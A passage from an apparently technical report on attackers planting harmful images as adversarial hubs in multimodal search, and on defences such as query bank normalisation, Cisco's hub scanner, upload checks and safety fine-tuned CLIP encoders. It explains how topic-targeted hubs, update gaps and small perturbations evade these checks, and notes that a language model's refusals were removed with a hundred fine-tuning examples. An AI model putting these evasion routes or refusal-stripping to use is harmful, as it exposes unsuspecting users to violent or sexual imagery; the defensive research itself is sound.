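| Harmful image in the top ten, no attack | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |
| Harmful image in the top ten, with the attack | 3,004 | 2,983 | 5,987 |
| Caused by the attack | 2,994 | 993 | 3,987 |

The planted picture accounts for 3,000 of the 3,004 exposures in searches on the topic. The other four come from the 0.2% base rate in the 2,000 searches it doesn't reach. In the remaining searches, the planted picture accounts for 995 exposures and the base rate for 1,988, a total of 2,983. Attributing all 5,987 exposures to the attack, without subtracting the base rate, would overstate its effect by 50%.

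The overall rate rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, but for people who search for the chosen topic, it rises from 0.2% to 60%. An average over all searches could therefore make a targeted attack look minor.

The base rate matters even more for words like those Birhane's team tried. If 30% of searches on the topic already returned a harmful image, the same attack would raise the number of harmful exposures from 1,500 to 3,600. It would add 2,100 exposures instead of 2,994, because many of the people it reached would have seen something harmful anyway.

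Suppose the platform's filter checks each picture once, at upload, and catches 90% of pictures like this one. The average falls to about 400 exposures per planted picture, but each picture is either blocked and causes none, or gets through and causes all 3,987. An attacker who uploads 20 different versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one past the filter, if the filter's mistakes are independent.

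### What a complete test would record

A complete test would use real searches, including very short ones, in the proportions people make them. People should judge whether each search is benign before they see its results, and the attacker should prepare with a separate sample of searches. The gallery should contain about the same share of harmful images as a real collection. MS COCO is unsuitable because its share would be close to zero.

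The researchers would then run the same queries on four versions of the gallery.

| Gallery | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | The base rate |
| With a harmful picture added, unaltered | Whether the picture ranks high without manipulation |
| With the same picture added, manipulated | The effect of the attack |
| With a harmless picture added, manipulated in the same way | Whether harmful pictures are harder to promote |

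The tests need the unaltered harmful picture as a comparison, because without it nobody could tell whether the manipulation mattered or whether adding the picture was enough for it to reach people who did not ask for it.

For every search, researchers should save the ranked list after the cosine-similarity search, after the filter, after any reordering, and as the user would see it, including whether the system blurs each picture. They should record which items they planted, where those items ranked, and which results were harmful. Position matters because many people never look at the tenth result. Researchers should also report each kind of harm separately. The 28 categories that Poppi and colleagues use range from violence and nudity to theft and mental health issues, and a single total would hide large differences in how much a picture could upset someone.

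Automatic labels would not be accurate enough for this. People who checked 1,000 generated pairs for Poppi's team agreed with the automatic image labels 81% of the time. Even a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless picture in 200 would flag an image in about 5% of top-ten lists, which is 25 times the base rate in the invented example. People would have to check the flagged pictures, and also a sample of the rest to estimate how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

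The test would also have to be large. With a base rate of 0.2%, 5,000 queries would produce only about ten harmful results, and chance could easily make that seven or thirteen. If 5,000 queries produced none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.06%, or 600 exposures per million searches.

The researchers would need many planted pictures too, because a filter's decision on one picture affects every search that picture would have reached. A hundred harmful pictures, as many as the hubs in Zhang's main test, would at least give a rough idea of how often such pictures get past a filter. The attacker should also know about the filter and try to fool both it and the ranking at once. Otherwise the test would overstate how well the filter works.

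## Finding and demoting items that appear too often

A platform can detect a universal hub because the hub appears in unusually many search results, whatever picture it shows. The platform can automatically lower the scores of such items, or scan the gallery for them and have people review what it finds. Researchers have tested both approaches on hubs made from ordinary pictures or from bare vectors, so their results show how well a platform can catch items that appear unusually often but provide little evidence about harmful images.

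### Rescaling scores with typical queries

Bogolin and colleagues designed query bank normalisation to correct natural hubs. The platform stores a set of typical queries, called the query bank, and runs them all in advance. It records how similar each gallery item is to each stored query. The items that rank first for at least one stored query form the activation set.

When a user's query arrives, the system ranks the gallery by cosine similarity as usual and looks at the top item. If that item isn't in the activation set, the ranking stands. If it is, the system recalculates every item's score for this query:

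new score = exp(β × cos(q, v)) / Σᵢ exp(β × cos(bᵢ, v))

Here q is the user's query, v is the item, b₁ to bₙ are the stored queries, and β controls the strength of the correction (Bogolin's team found that β = 20 worked best). The top of the fraction grows with the item's match to this query, and the bottom grows with its match to queries in general.

The cosines in this example are invented.

| Query | Photograph of a dog | Universal hub |
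|---|---|---|
| Stored: "a bowl of fruit" | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Stored: "a bus in traffic" | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Stored: "a dog running on grass" | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Stored: "two people at a desk" | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| User's: "a dog on a beach" | 0.31 | 0.39 |

The hub scores higher than the photograph on cosine similarity alone. But the hub is in the activation set because it ranked first for the stored queries, so the system rescales the scores. The photograph's new score is exp(20 × 0.31) ≈ 493 divided by 408, or 1.21. The hub's is 2,441 divided by 9,860, or 0.25, so the photograph now ranks first.

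The stored queries need to resemble real ones. In a test on video search, using 5,000 captions from the same collection raised R@1 from 14.9% to 17.0%. With 5,000 descriptions of film scenes instead, rescaling every search lowered R@1 to 11.6%. Checking the activation set first kept R@1 at 14.9%, the same as without rescaling.

### Results for universal and topic hubs

Zhang and colleagues tested the method against their own hubs, using ImageBind and the MS COCO gallery. The table shows how often the hub appeared, as a percentage.

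| Hub and queries | R@1, no defence | R@1, with defence | R@10, no defence | R@10, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, all queries | 85.1 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 12.2 |
| Cluster, target queries | 100.0 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Cluster, other queries | 8.6 | 0.1 | 18.4 | 7.6 |
| Single word, target queries | 28.6 | 22.9 | 61.7 | 53.6 |
| Single word, other queries | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

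With the defence, the universal hub never ranked first, and R@1 for the correct photographs recovered from 10.9% to 49.7%. The defence also raised R@1 slightly when the gallery contained no hub, from 48.4% to 49.9%.

However, the universal hub still reached the top ten for 12.2% of captions, or about 3,000 searches, probably because of the check on the top item. Without the defence, some other picture beat the hub in 14.9% of searches. If that picture wasn't in the activation set, the system left the ranking alone, with the hub just below first place, where most people would still see a shocking picture. Rescaling every search would presumably push the hub down in those searches too, but it would bring back the damage from a poorly matched query bank.

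Hubs aimed at one topic mostly escape demotion. Zhang's team explain that the queries these hubs target differ greatly from the typical queries in the bank. Suppose the hub in the example were aimed at beaches, with a cosine of 0.45 for the user's query but no more than 0.12 for any stored query. It would not come first for any stored query, so it would stay out of the activation set and keep its rank. If the system rescaled its score anyway, the hub would do even better, because the score would be divided by a very small number.

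A larger bank would contain only a few queries about beaches. Each cluster in Zhang's test held about one caption in a thousand, so 5,000 typical queries would include about five on the hub's topic.

The defence can make a topic hub harder to detect. It cut the number of unrelated captions for which a cluster hub ranked first from about 2,150 to about 25, while the hub kept first place for nearly all its target queries. A platform that looks for hubs by counting how often items appear in the final results would see far fewer appearances, so it should count them before rescaling.

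### A cheaper correction

Large platforms might need a bank of millions or billions of queries, and comparing them all with every gallery item is expensive. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, proposed a shortcut that uses only the k stored queries closest to each item:

new score = cos(q, v) − α × (average cosine between v and its k closest stored queries)

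With a fast index, this is more than a hundred times quicker than comparing everything. It works well on natural hubs. With CLIP on MS COCO, the most popular photograph came first for 162 captions before the correction, and no photograph came first for more than 48 afterwards.

Demotion works less well on adversarial hubs. Zhang's team found that their universal hubs still had an R@1 of 3.3% and an R@10 of 45.2%, so one picture reached the top ten for about 11,300 captions.

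The earlier example suggests why. With k = 2 and α = 0.75, the photograph scores 0.31 − 0.13 = 0.18 and the hub scores 0.39 − 0.30 = 0.09, so the photograph ranks first. Adding a second stored query about dogs, with a cosine of 0.30 for the photograph and 0.39 for the hub, raises the average cosine of the photograph's two closest queries to 0.30. The photograph's score drops to 0.085, and the hub ranks first with 0.094. The shortcut doesn't count how many queries an item matches, so a hub close to thousands of queries loses little more than a photograph close to two. Full query bank normalisation adds up all the matches and would still rank the photograph first.

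### Uploads between updates

Zhang's results assume that the platform updates its similarities and activation set whenever someone adds an item. Zhang calls this the diligent defence and considers it too computationally demanding for a large, constantly changing gallery. The lazy alternative is to update at intervals. A hub uploaded just after an update is missing from the activation set, so it can rank without being demoted until the next update. If updates are weekly, an attacker could keep a hub in the results for nearly a week and then upload a new one.

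A platform may be able to close this gap without recalculating everything, by comparing just the new item with the stored queries. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) describes an upload check that counts how many stored queries would have the new item among their top results, and rejects the item if the count exceeds a limit that only 1% of legitimate items exceed. The amount of computation doesn't grow with the gallery. The check stops broad hubs before anyone sees them, although the tests used text passages instead of images.

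### Altering every picture before indexing

Processing every picture first, as in the JPEG tests on Collisio, might also weaken hubs. Zhang and colleagues tried compression, blurring, colour changes, flips, and small shifts of position and perspective. These changes lowered the R@1 of ordinary search by an average of 14.1%, whereas query bank normalisation slightly improved it. As in Zhu's tests, an attacker who anticipates the processing keeps part of the effect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, such an attack still had an R@1 of 24.6% on ImageBind.

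Gentler processing has fewer drawbacks but is less effective. *FAIRP* tested planted pictures after light compression, a slight blur, a 3% crop, and shrinking to 90% followed by enlargement. Most of the attacks that had worked before still worked, and resizing weakened them the most.

*Purification* is a more thorough treatment, in which an image generator redraws each picture to remove hidden patterns. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested it on 335,135 images. The retrieval rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.65 for perturbed pictures but by only 0.27 for planted pictures with no perturbation. Purification also lowered the accuracy of the system's answers without any attack, from 0.82 to 0.70. It took about 23 hours on four A100s, which are powerful data centre processors, so a million pictures would take them nearly three days.

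### Cisco's hub scanner

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* presents an open-source scanner from Cisco, the network equipment company. It runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears in the top 20, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches. It then measures how unusual each count is with a robust z-score, which in its simplest form is

z = (count − median count) / MAD

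where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the counts from their own median. An ordinary z-score uses the mean and standard deviation, which a hub distorts. Suppose seven items appear 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 8,000 times. The last is only about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, because it has inflated both figures. But the median is 40 and the MAD is 10, so its robust z-score is 796.

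The scanner also groups the queries by meaning and measures how evenly an item's appearances are spread across the groups:

spread = −Σ p log p / log n

where p is the share of the item's appearances that come from a given group and n is the number of groups. The spread is 1 for an item that appears equally often in every group and 0 for an item confined to one. Universal hubs scored 0.92, and hubs aimed at a topic scored 0.06. This measure helps to find the former but not the latter.

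The stability test adds a little noise to the queries and checks whether an item keeps appearing, as one near the centre should. The counts for gradient-made hubs like Zhang's changed by less than 4%. Cisco's team also made simpler hubs by averaging embeddings, and their counts changed by up to 68%. The paper credits the test with catching these simpler hubs, which is confusing because the scanner treats steady counts as suspicious.

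Two further scans break the counts down by topic and by modality. The topic scan calculates popularity separately for each subject, to find items that dominate one subject and hardly appear elsewhere. The modality scan looks for items that appear unusually often for queries of another type, such as an image that keeps coming up for text queries. This could help in a collection that mixes text and images, but it adds nothing to the basic count in a search engine where every query is text and every item is an image, because every appearance is then for a query of another type.

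### Hubs found and false alarms

Cisco's team planted ten universal hubs in each of two image galleries of about 5,000 items, one of food photographs and one from MS COCO. They sent the highest-scoring items for review, up to a fixed share of the gallery called the alert budget. The results were the same in both galleries.

| Alert budget | Items reviewed | Hubs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
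| 0.2% | 10 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 1 |
| 0.4% | 20 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 10 |

A figure caption in the paper gives recall as 100% with a review budget of 0.1%. That can't be right, because this budget covers only five or six items and there are ten hubs.

The results are good, but the test was easy. The smaller budget happens to equal the number of planted hubs, which a real platform wouldn't know. The hubs were also vectors optimised directly, not made from images. A perturbed photograph usually can't get quite as close to the centre of the queries, so real hubs might stand out a little less.

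In a gallery of one million, a 0.2% budget sends 2,000 items to review. At half a minute each, that is about 17 hours of work per scan, and a 0.4% budget would double it. If the gallery contained ten hubs and the scan caught them all, 1,990 of the 2,000 alerts would still be false.

A fixed score threshold might avoid most of this. Cisco's team scanned a million text passages with no planted hubs and found that all scored below 10, while the hubs in their small galleries had scored between 13 and 17. A platform that reviewed only items scoring above 10 would have had no false alarms in that collection. But the scan covered only text, so the false alarm rate for a large image gallery is unknown.

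Scores from galleries of such different sizes may not be comparable either. The scanner runs 10,000 queries and takes 20 results from each, for a total of 200,000 results. In a gallery of 5,000, the average item appears 40 times. In a gallery of a million, at least 800,000 items never appear, so the median and the MAD are both zero, and the MAD has to be replaced with another value to avoid dividing by zero.

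The results also depend on the choice of sample queries. In Cisco's evaluation, half were random gallery items and half were the centres of groups of items. Li and colleagues tried a similar hit count on text databases, with sample queries taken from the stored items. In one database, removing the most popular items cut the planted share of top-ten results from 76.97% to 7.09% when the attacker had placed hubs among the stored items, but only from 93.36% to 91.90% when the hubs were where users' questions lie. Many encoders also place captions some distance from images, so a scan of an image gallery should probably use real text queries. Cisco's scanner can include them if the platform has them.

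### What topic scans recover

Cisco's team tested the topic scan by planting ten hubs aimed at particular subjects alongside 15 harmless universal hubs. A scan of the whole gallery found none of the ten, because the universal hubs filled the alert budget. When the team restricted the queries to the target subject, the scan found all ten.

The whole-gallery scan's scores would rank a topic hub above a randomly chosen harmless item 99.5% of the time. But in a gallery of a million, about 5,000 harmless items could still rank above a typical topic hub, more than twice as many as a 0.2% budget covers.

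The perfect result also depended on knowing which subject to scan. A platform would have to scan every subject, and each scan produces its own alerts. With 40 subjects, the number in Cisco's MS COCO test, and 2,000 alerts for each, reviewers could face up to 80,000 items. An attacker could also choose a subject narrower than the platform's categories. If the platform scans "sport" and the hub appears only in searches for one local football club, it could appear in too few of the thousands of sports queries to stand out.

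### A harmful picture that few people see

A picture can do harm without appearing in many searches. In an invented example, a platform has a million pictures and 100 million searches a day. Someone plants a violent picture for a search that makes up one in 100,000, perhaps the name of a children's cartoon. The picture reaches the top ten for 60% of those searches, or about 600 a day. A scan of 10,000 randomly chosen searches would include the cartoon's name only about one time in ten.

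Counting every search wouldn't help either. With ten results per search, the average picture on this platform appears 1,000 times a day, and the violent one appears less often than that. Cisco's team lists attacks with low hit rates among the scanner's limitations.

Pathak and Sharma's experiments on text show how easily rare items get past an upload check. For 50.6% of the queries they tried, a single text aimed at that query alone passed the check and reached the top results. They also planted groups of ten texts, with each group filling the results for one query. The best classifier they could train on the information available at upload caught only 4.2% of these attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%, because the groups looked just like legitimate uploads on an obscure subject.

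A monitor that tracked actual searches did much better, catching all 300 attacks at the same false alarm rate. It looked for new groups of items that appeared for one search and hardly any others, whereas new legitimate material tended to appear for many related searches. Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that an attacker could target popular searches, wait until the items are no longer new, or make fake searches to simulate demand.

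One violent picture among nine ordinary ones is also a different pattern from ten new texts that fill a results list. Many legitimate pictures, such as a photograph of a village chapel, appear for only one or two searches, so a monitor strict enough to flag a lone picture would probably flag many of them too. The platform would need to check what a picture shows, or hear from someone who has seen it, to tell the violent ones from the legitimate ones.

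## Training encoders to keep harmful images away

Safety fine-tuning is one possible defence against the harmful pictures that a hub scanner misses. It means training the encoder further so that it embeds violent, sexual and other harmful material differently. The platform then swaps in the new encoder and runs its search as before.

Since 2023, researchers have developed a series of such methods by adapting CLIP. They designed and tested them mainly for cases where people ask for harmful content. The training formulas mostly pull a harmful picture towards an ordinary one, so they do not necessarily move harmful pictures away from benign queries.

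### Safe-CLIP and its paired data

*Safe-CLIP* introduced the basic method and a dataset called ViSU, which contains about 165,000 sets, each with a COCO photograph, its caption, a harmful rewrite of the caption, and an image generated from the rewrite. To write the harmful captions, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, a Meta language model that normally refuses such requests. A hundred hand-checked examples were enough to stop the refusals. The rewrites cover 20 categories, including violence, nudity and drug use.

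During training, a frozen copy of the original CLIP supplies the targets. One of the penalties is

−cos( f(harmful picture), f₀(photograph) ) − cos( f(harmful caption), f₀(ordinary caption) )

where f is the encoder in training and f₀ is the frozen copy. Training lowers this quantity, so it moves the harmful picture to where CLIP used to put the ordinary photograph, and the harmful caption to where CLIP used to put the ordinary one. (Park's team did the reverse with RoCOCO's altered captions, which they pushed away from the originals.) A second penalty pulls the harmful caption towards the photograph and the harmful picture towards the ordinary caption, while pushing both away from the other sets in the batch. Two more penalties preserve what CLIP already does well, by keeping ordinary photographs and captions near their old embeddings and matched with each other.

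The two standard tests measure normal search quality and how well the encoder redirects people who ask for something harmful. In the safe-to-safe test, the encoder gets an ordinary caption and has to find the matching photograph among 5,000 ordinary photographs. In the unsafe-to-safe test, it gets a harmful caption and searches those photographs together with the 5,000 harmful pictures. It succeeds only if it returns the ordinary photograph from the same set as the caption.

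Safe-CLIP raised R@1 from 2.0% to 8.0% in the unsafe-to-safe test and from 36.8% to 45.9% in the safe-to-safe test. The safe-to-safe gain probably didn't come from the safety training, because the training and test captions both come from COCO and any further training on them helps. A version trained without the redirection penalties had a safe-to-safe R@10 of 83.7%, compared with 81.8% for Safe-CLIP, so redirection seems to have lowered R@10 by about two points.

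The researchers also tested an encoder trained on DataComp, a web collection whose makers had filtered out unsafe content. In searches using harmful captions on a pool that included real harmful images, this encoder ranked a harmful image first about as often as CLIP did. Filtering the training data evidently could not replace safety fine-tuning.

### HySAC and hyperbolic space

Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) object in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* that an encoder trained to ignore harmful content becomes worse at recognising it. Their encoder, HySAC, learns from the same ViSU data but places harmful items in a separate region.

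HySAC does this in hyperbolic space, which has much more room far from its centre than ordinary space does. A circle with a radius of 5 has a circumference of about 31 on a flat surface, but about 466 on a hyperbolic surface with the standard curvature of −1. The extra room suits branching hierarchies, in which a few general ideas sit near the centre and many specific ones sit further out. Distance from the centre also affects the ranking, because HySAC scores items by hyperbolic distance instead of cosine similarity.

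HySAC's training arranges each ViSU set in a fixed order from the centre outwards: the ordinary caption, the photograph, the harmful caption, and finally the harmful picture. Each item has a cone that opens away from the centre, and the next item in the order should lie inside it. The penalty is

max(0, angle of the next item from the cone's axis − half the cone's width)

which is zero for an item inside the cone and grows as the item moves further outside. Contrastive penalties also pull together all four combinations of a picture and a caption from the same set, including the harmful picture and the ordinary caption.

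The order treats a harmful scene as a more specific version of a harmless one. That is reasonable when a man in a bath becomes a man in a bath of blood, but it makes less sense when a hug becomes a killing, because a killing is not a type of hug.

At search time, the system can move a query inwards along a straight line until it reaches the typical distance of ordinary items. With this step, HySAC's R@1 was 30.5% in the unsafe-to-safe test and 49.8% in the safe-to-safe test. A version trained without cones scored 4.1% and 52.3%, so the cones lowered safe-to-safe R@1 by about 2.5 points. Both the hyperbolic geometry and the cones seem necessary, because the same cones in ordinary space gave an unsafe-to-safe R@1 of only 2.1%, and Safe-CLIP's penalties in hyperbolic space gave 5.1%.

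### SafeR-CLIP and closer targets

*SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the damage from safety fine-tuning to ViSU's pairs. In one set, the harmful caption describes a gun on a table next to a child, while the ordinary caption describes a cake next to some fruit. In another, the harmful caption describes a man robbing a grocery store and the ordinary one describes a snowboarder. Training on such pairs forces the encoder to make large, arbitrary changes. Safe-CLIP's contrastive penalty also pushes the gun caption away from every other photograph in the batch, even one that shows a child at a table and would be a better match.

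SafeR-CLIP therefore ignores ViSU's pairing. For each harmful caption, it finds the ordinary caption that the original CLIP considers closest, and uses that caption and its photograph as the targets. The contrastive penalty for a harmful picture becomes

log( 1 + exp( cos(picture, its harmful caption) − cos(picture, closest ordinary caption) ) )

so training pushes the picture away from only one thing, its own harmful caption. Training starts with the sets whose captions are most alike and adds harder ones later.

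The table gives text-to-image results on ViSU, in per cent. Labelling accuracy is the average share of pictures the encoder labels correctly across 11 other datasets. It shows how much general knowledge the encoder kept.

| Encoder | Source | Safe-to-safe, R@1 | Unsafe-to-safe, R@1 | Labelling accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Yousaf and colleagues | 36.8 | 2.8 | 74.3 |
| CLIP, trained on ordinary pairs only | Yousaf and colleagues | 54.5 | 2.0 | 67.3 |
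| Safe-CLIP, retrained | Yousaf and colleagues | 49.1 | 14.5 | 52.2 |
| SafeR-CLIP | Yousaf and colleagues | 52.0 | 27.9 | 60.2 |
| Safe-CLIP | HySAC paper | 45.9 | 8.0 | – |
| HySAC | HySAC paper | 49.8 | 30.5 | – |

The second row is the fairest comparison for ordinary search, because that encoder was trained on the same ordinary pairs without the safety penalties. Compared with it, SafeR-CLIP lost 2.5 points of R@1 and Safe-CLIP lost 5.4. The loss of general knowledge is larger. SafeR-CLIP's labelling accuracy is 14 points below CLIP's, and about half of that drop comes from the COCO training alone. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, accuracy fell from 77.7% for CLIP to 52.3% for SafeR-CLIP. SafeR-CLIP would therefore serve a garden shop worse than CLIP, even though it scores better at finding COCO photographs.

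Yousaf and colleagues also built NSFWCaps, a benchmark of 1,000 closely matched sets. On it, SafeR-CLIP's unsafe-to-safe R@1 was 79.5%, compared with 35.4% for Safe-CLIP. The low scores on ViSU therefore partly reflect its mismatched pairs, since an encoder should not be expected to match a grocery robbery with a snowboarder. But selecting sets with very similar captions may also favour a method that redirects to the closest caption.

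### ShieldCLIP and separate safety labels

Every generated picture and caption counts as unsafe in ViSU, although many aren't. When people checked 1,000 sets, they judged 89.6% of the generated captions to be unsafe, but only 73.2% of the generated pictures. A caption about fraud, for example, may produce a picture of an ordinary office.

Poppi and colleagues tried to keep harmful images away from people who did not ask for them by developing ShieldCLIP. They trained it on ViSUv2, a dataset of 195,000 sets based on photographs from COCO and Flickr30k. The training depends on the combination of separate safety labels in each set.

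| Generated caption | Generated picture | Share of sets | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% | Moves both to their real counterparts and keeps them matched with each other |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% | Moves the caption towards its real counterpart and the safe picture |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% | Moves the picture towards its real counterpart and the safe caption |
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% | Keeps both near their original embeddings |

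In ShieldCLIP's main text-to-image test, a harmful picture came first for 95.2% of harmful captions with the original CLIP, 62.9% with Safe-CLIP and 3.5% with ShieldCLIP. Better data explains part of the improvement, because Safe-CLIP's rate fell to 34.9% when the ShieldCLIP team retrained it on ViSUv2. The new penalties seem to account for the rest. In image-to-text search, however, the retrained Safe-CLIP did better than ShieldCLIP on the same dataset, with a rate of 15.2% compared with ShieldCLIP's 20.8%.

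ShieldCLIP also keeps more of CLIP's general knowledge. Its average accuracy across six labelling datasets is 78.6%, compared with 80.2% for CLIP, 77.1% for SafeR-CLIP and 73.4% for Safe-CLIP. Its largest loss is on pictures of food, where accuracy fell from 88.1% to 79.5%. The paper gives no safe-to-safe retrieval scores, although the team used recall to decide when to stop training. It is therefore unclear how much ShieldCLIP affects ordinary search.

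The balance between safety and quality is adjustable. Putting more weight on preserving ordinary content raised the harmful rate in the main test to 18.9%. Putting more weight on redirection lowered it to 1.5%, but an image generator that used the encoder then produced worse pictures that matched their prompts less well.

A low harmful rate doesn't by itself mean that a search works, since an encoder that returned the same harmless image for every query would score 0.0%. In one experiment, the team removed the contrastive penalties and kept only the ones that pull embeddings together. The harmful rate fell to 0.0% in text-to-image search but rose to 100% in image-to-text search, and the encoder became almost useless for generating pictures.

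### Tests with real harmful images

For a more realistic test, ShieldCLIP's team took 1,000 real harmful images from each of three sources and mixed them with safe pictures from LAION-400M. NudeNet and a list of web addresses supplied nudity and pornography. SMID, a database made for research on moral psychology, supplied scenes of harm and discrimination, among other things. The queries were unsafe captions from ViSUv2. The table shows the percentage of queries for which a harmful image came first.

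| Source of harmful images | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC | SafeR-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 57.1 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Web addresses | 55.2 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| SMID | 47.8 | 16.4 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

These reductions are large and show that training on generated pictures carries over to real ones. But the absolute rates depend heavily on the test. For CLIP and the NudeNet images, the HySAC paper's figures imply a harmful rate of 21.8%, while Yousaf and colleagues report 99.6%. The choice of queries explains some of this gap. *Safe-CLIP* used captions that matched the type of image and reports 57.1%, the same rate as ShieldCLIP's team. HySAC's team used harmful captions of all kinds, most of which have nothing to do with nudity. It is less clear why Yousaf's rate is so high.

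The disagreement affects the newer methods too. SafeR-CLIP's rate for NudeNet is 0.0% in the table but 27.0% in its own paper. In image-to-text search, the difference is reversed, with ShieldCLIP's team reporting 70.3% and Yousaf's team reporting 10.7%. Small differences between the methods mean little until someone reruns them all on one fixed set of images and queries.

This test also counts any safe picture as a success, even one that has nothing to do with the query. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge in the HySAC paper that they couldn't check relevance, because no dataset pairs real harmful images with suitable safe alternatives.

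### What happens to benign searches

None of these tests runs benign queries on a gallery that contains harmful pictures, so the results don't directly show whether safety fine-tuning protects people who never asked for anything harmful.

Safe-CLIP and ShieldCLIP are trained to move the embedding of a harmful picture towards that of an ordinary photograph, and SafeR-CLIP does the same with a photograph that matches the harmful picture more closely. This makes sense when the harmful picture is the query, because the user then gets a harmless caption. But when the harmful picture is in the gallery, the same training could cause it to be returned to users who searched for something harmless.

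Suppose, using invented numbers, that for the query "a man hugging a child" the right photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.30, other family photographs have 0.25, and a picture of a man attacking a child has 0.20. After training, the encoder might embed the violent picture more like a hug, raising its score to 0.27 and moving it from below the family photographs to second place. A test that checks only the top result would miss this.

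ShieldCLIP's treatment of mixed sets raises the same concern more directly. When a harmless caption about an operating room has produced a disturbing picture of surgery, the training pulls the picture towards that caption, strengthening a match that a platform would want to prevent.

Indirect evidence suggests that the effect is small, at least for the top result. ShieldCLIP moves harmful captions close to ordinary ones, so a redirected query should behave much like a benign one. In the main test, redirected queries returned a harmful picture first only 3.5% of the time, even though the pool contained a harmful picture made from the query itself. The real photograph usually still matches the query better than a harmful picture that training has moved only approximately to its intended position. The same reasoning is less reassuring for Safe-CLIP, whose rate was 62.9%.

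HySAC has the best theoretical case for protecting benign searches. Its contrastive penalties also pull a harmful picture towards the ordinary caption, but its cones keep the harmful picture further from the centre than the ordinary photograph. A benign query near the centre should therefore be closer to the ordinary photograph than to the harmful picture. Anyone with ViSU's test pictures could check this by searching the mixed gallery with the ordinary captions.

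### If the attacker perturbs the picture

Even if an encoder keeps unaltered harmful images away from benign queries, a perturbed one might still appear in the results. None of the four papers tested this.

Several of these papers report "robustness", but they use the word to mean something other than resistance to manipulated images. In the HySAC paper, it means that the encoder still works on ordinary datasets after training. On COCO, for example, HySAC found the right photograph among the first five results for 75.1% of captions, compared with 61.1% for CLIP. *Safe-CLIP* and Yousaf's team use it for tests on real rather than generated harmful images, which nobody had altered to fool an encoder.

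ShieldCLIP does test adversarial text, using three existing collections of prompts, some of them written to get past safety measures. An image generator produced harmful pictures for 40% to 63% of these prompts with the original CLIP text encoder, and for at most 1.3% with ShieldCLIP's. This is a good result for image generation, but the prompts came from earlier work and were not adapted to ShieldCLIP. They also test only the text encoder, while a planted picture is processed by the image encoder.

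Perturbations would probably still work against encoders fine-tuned for safety. Fine-tuning may change where a violent image's embedding starts, but Zhang's hubs began as photographs whose embeddings were nearly at a right angle to the centre of the captions, so a few more degrees would give little protection. The penalties used in safety fine-tuning also do nothing to limit how far a small change in the pixels can move an embedding, whereas adversarial training is designed to do so. Lazzaro's team found that retraining CLIP to reduce gender bias gave no protection against perturbations, and safety fine-tuning is more like that kind of retraining than like adversarial training.

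HySAC's safe and harmful regions may also be too close together to stop an attacker. The team classified 442 pictures by their distance from the centre, counting those beyond a set limit as unsafe. With the limit at 0.53, HySAC wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe pictures and missed 6.8% of the unsafe ones. Raising the limit to 0.54 meant it missed 23.1% of the unsafe pictures, and lowering it to 0.52 meant it wrongly flagged 43.7% of the safe ones. Many pictures evidently lie within 0.01 of the limit, so a perturbation might only have to move a harmful picture slightly inwards for it to pass as safe.

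An attacker without the fine-tuned encoder would find the task harder. When Hu's team planted adverts made with the original CLIP, the adverts succeeded far less often against models fine-tuned on COCO or Flickr30k. Safety fine-tuning might hinder attackers less, because it deliberately keeps ordinary content near its old embeddings. Attackers may have the fine-tuned encoder anyway, since Safe-CLIP's trained models are public and ShieldCLIP's team has promised to publish theirs.

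### Objections to the training

Every search that uses an encoder trained this way depends on how harm was defined in the training data. ShieldCLIP's team expanded the 20 harm categories in the earlier ViSU dataset to 28 by grouping 578 harmful concepts by their CLIP embeddings and naming the new groups with help from ChatGPT. One group, "discrimination", contains "homophobia" and "transphobia" but also "LGBTQ+ individuals". A language model then used such concepts to write offensive captions, so the data could teach an encoder to associate LGBTQ+ people with harmful content.

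The separate labels reduce this risk, since training leaves alone any picture labelled safe. But the labels come from automatic classifiers, and Poppi and colleagues accept that these may reflect cultural biases and marginalise some communities. They describe ShieldCLIP as one step towards safer systems and say it still needs continuous monitoring. HySAC's team suggests that search system operators could set restrictions to suit local laws and values. This gives platforms more control but leaves out users' preferences.

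People also have good reasons to search for upsetting material. A historian may need photographs of a massacre, and a nurse may need pictures of wounds. An encoder that redirects their queries returns harmless images without any notice that the search has changed. ShieldCLIP's near-zero rates on SMID would be a serious fault in a news archive.

HySAC addresses this objection most directly, because it keeps harmful content findable. When it moved queries outwards instead of inwards, HySAC found the matching harmful picture in the mixed gallery 81.1% of the time, compared with 68.4% for CLIP and 47.7% for Safe-CLIP. A platform could offer this feature to adults who ask for it. Because the feature would also help someone who wants to misuse the system, the team decided that the public version would not support searches in the harmful direction, which makes it less useful to the historian.

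The synthetic training data has another weakness besides the mismatched pairs and wrong labels. In ViSU, every ordinary picture is a real photograph and every harmful one is generated. An encoder could therefore meet part of the training objective by learning to tell photographs from generated pictures, and it would look safer in any test built the same way. The tests with real harmful images rule out the worst version of this problem, since both the ordinary and the harmful pictures in them come from the web. ViSUv2 also weakens the link between generated and harmful pictures, because about 39% of its generated pictures are labeled safe.

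Outsiders can check only some of this. *Safe-CLIP* releases ViSU's captions to verified researchers but withholds the harmful pictures, and Yousaf's team also withholds the pictures in NSFWCaps, which is a sensible precaution against misuse. However, *Safe-CLIP* publishes the instructions and random seeds for regenerating its pictures, so another team could rebuild the gallery and run the missing tests with benign queries and perturbed images.

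## Suppressing weapon features inside the image encoder

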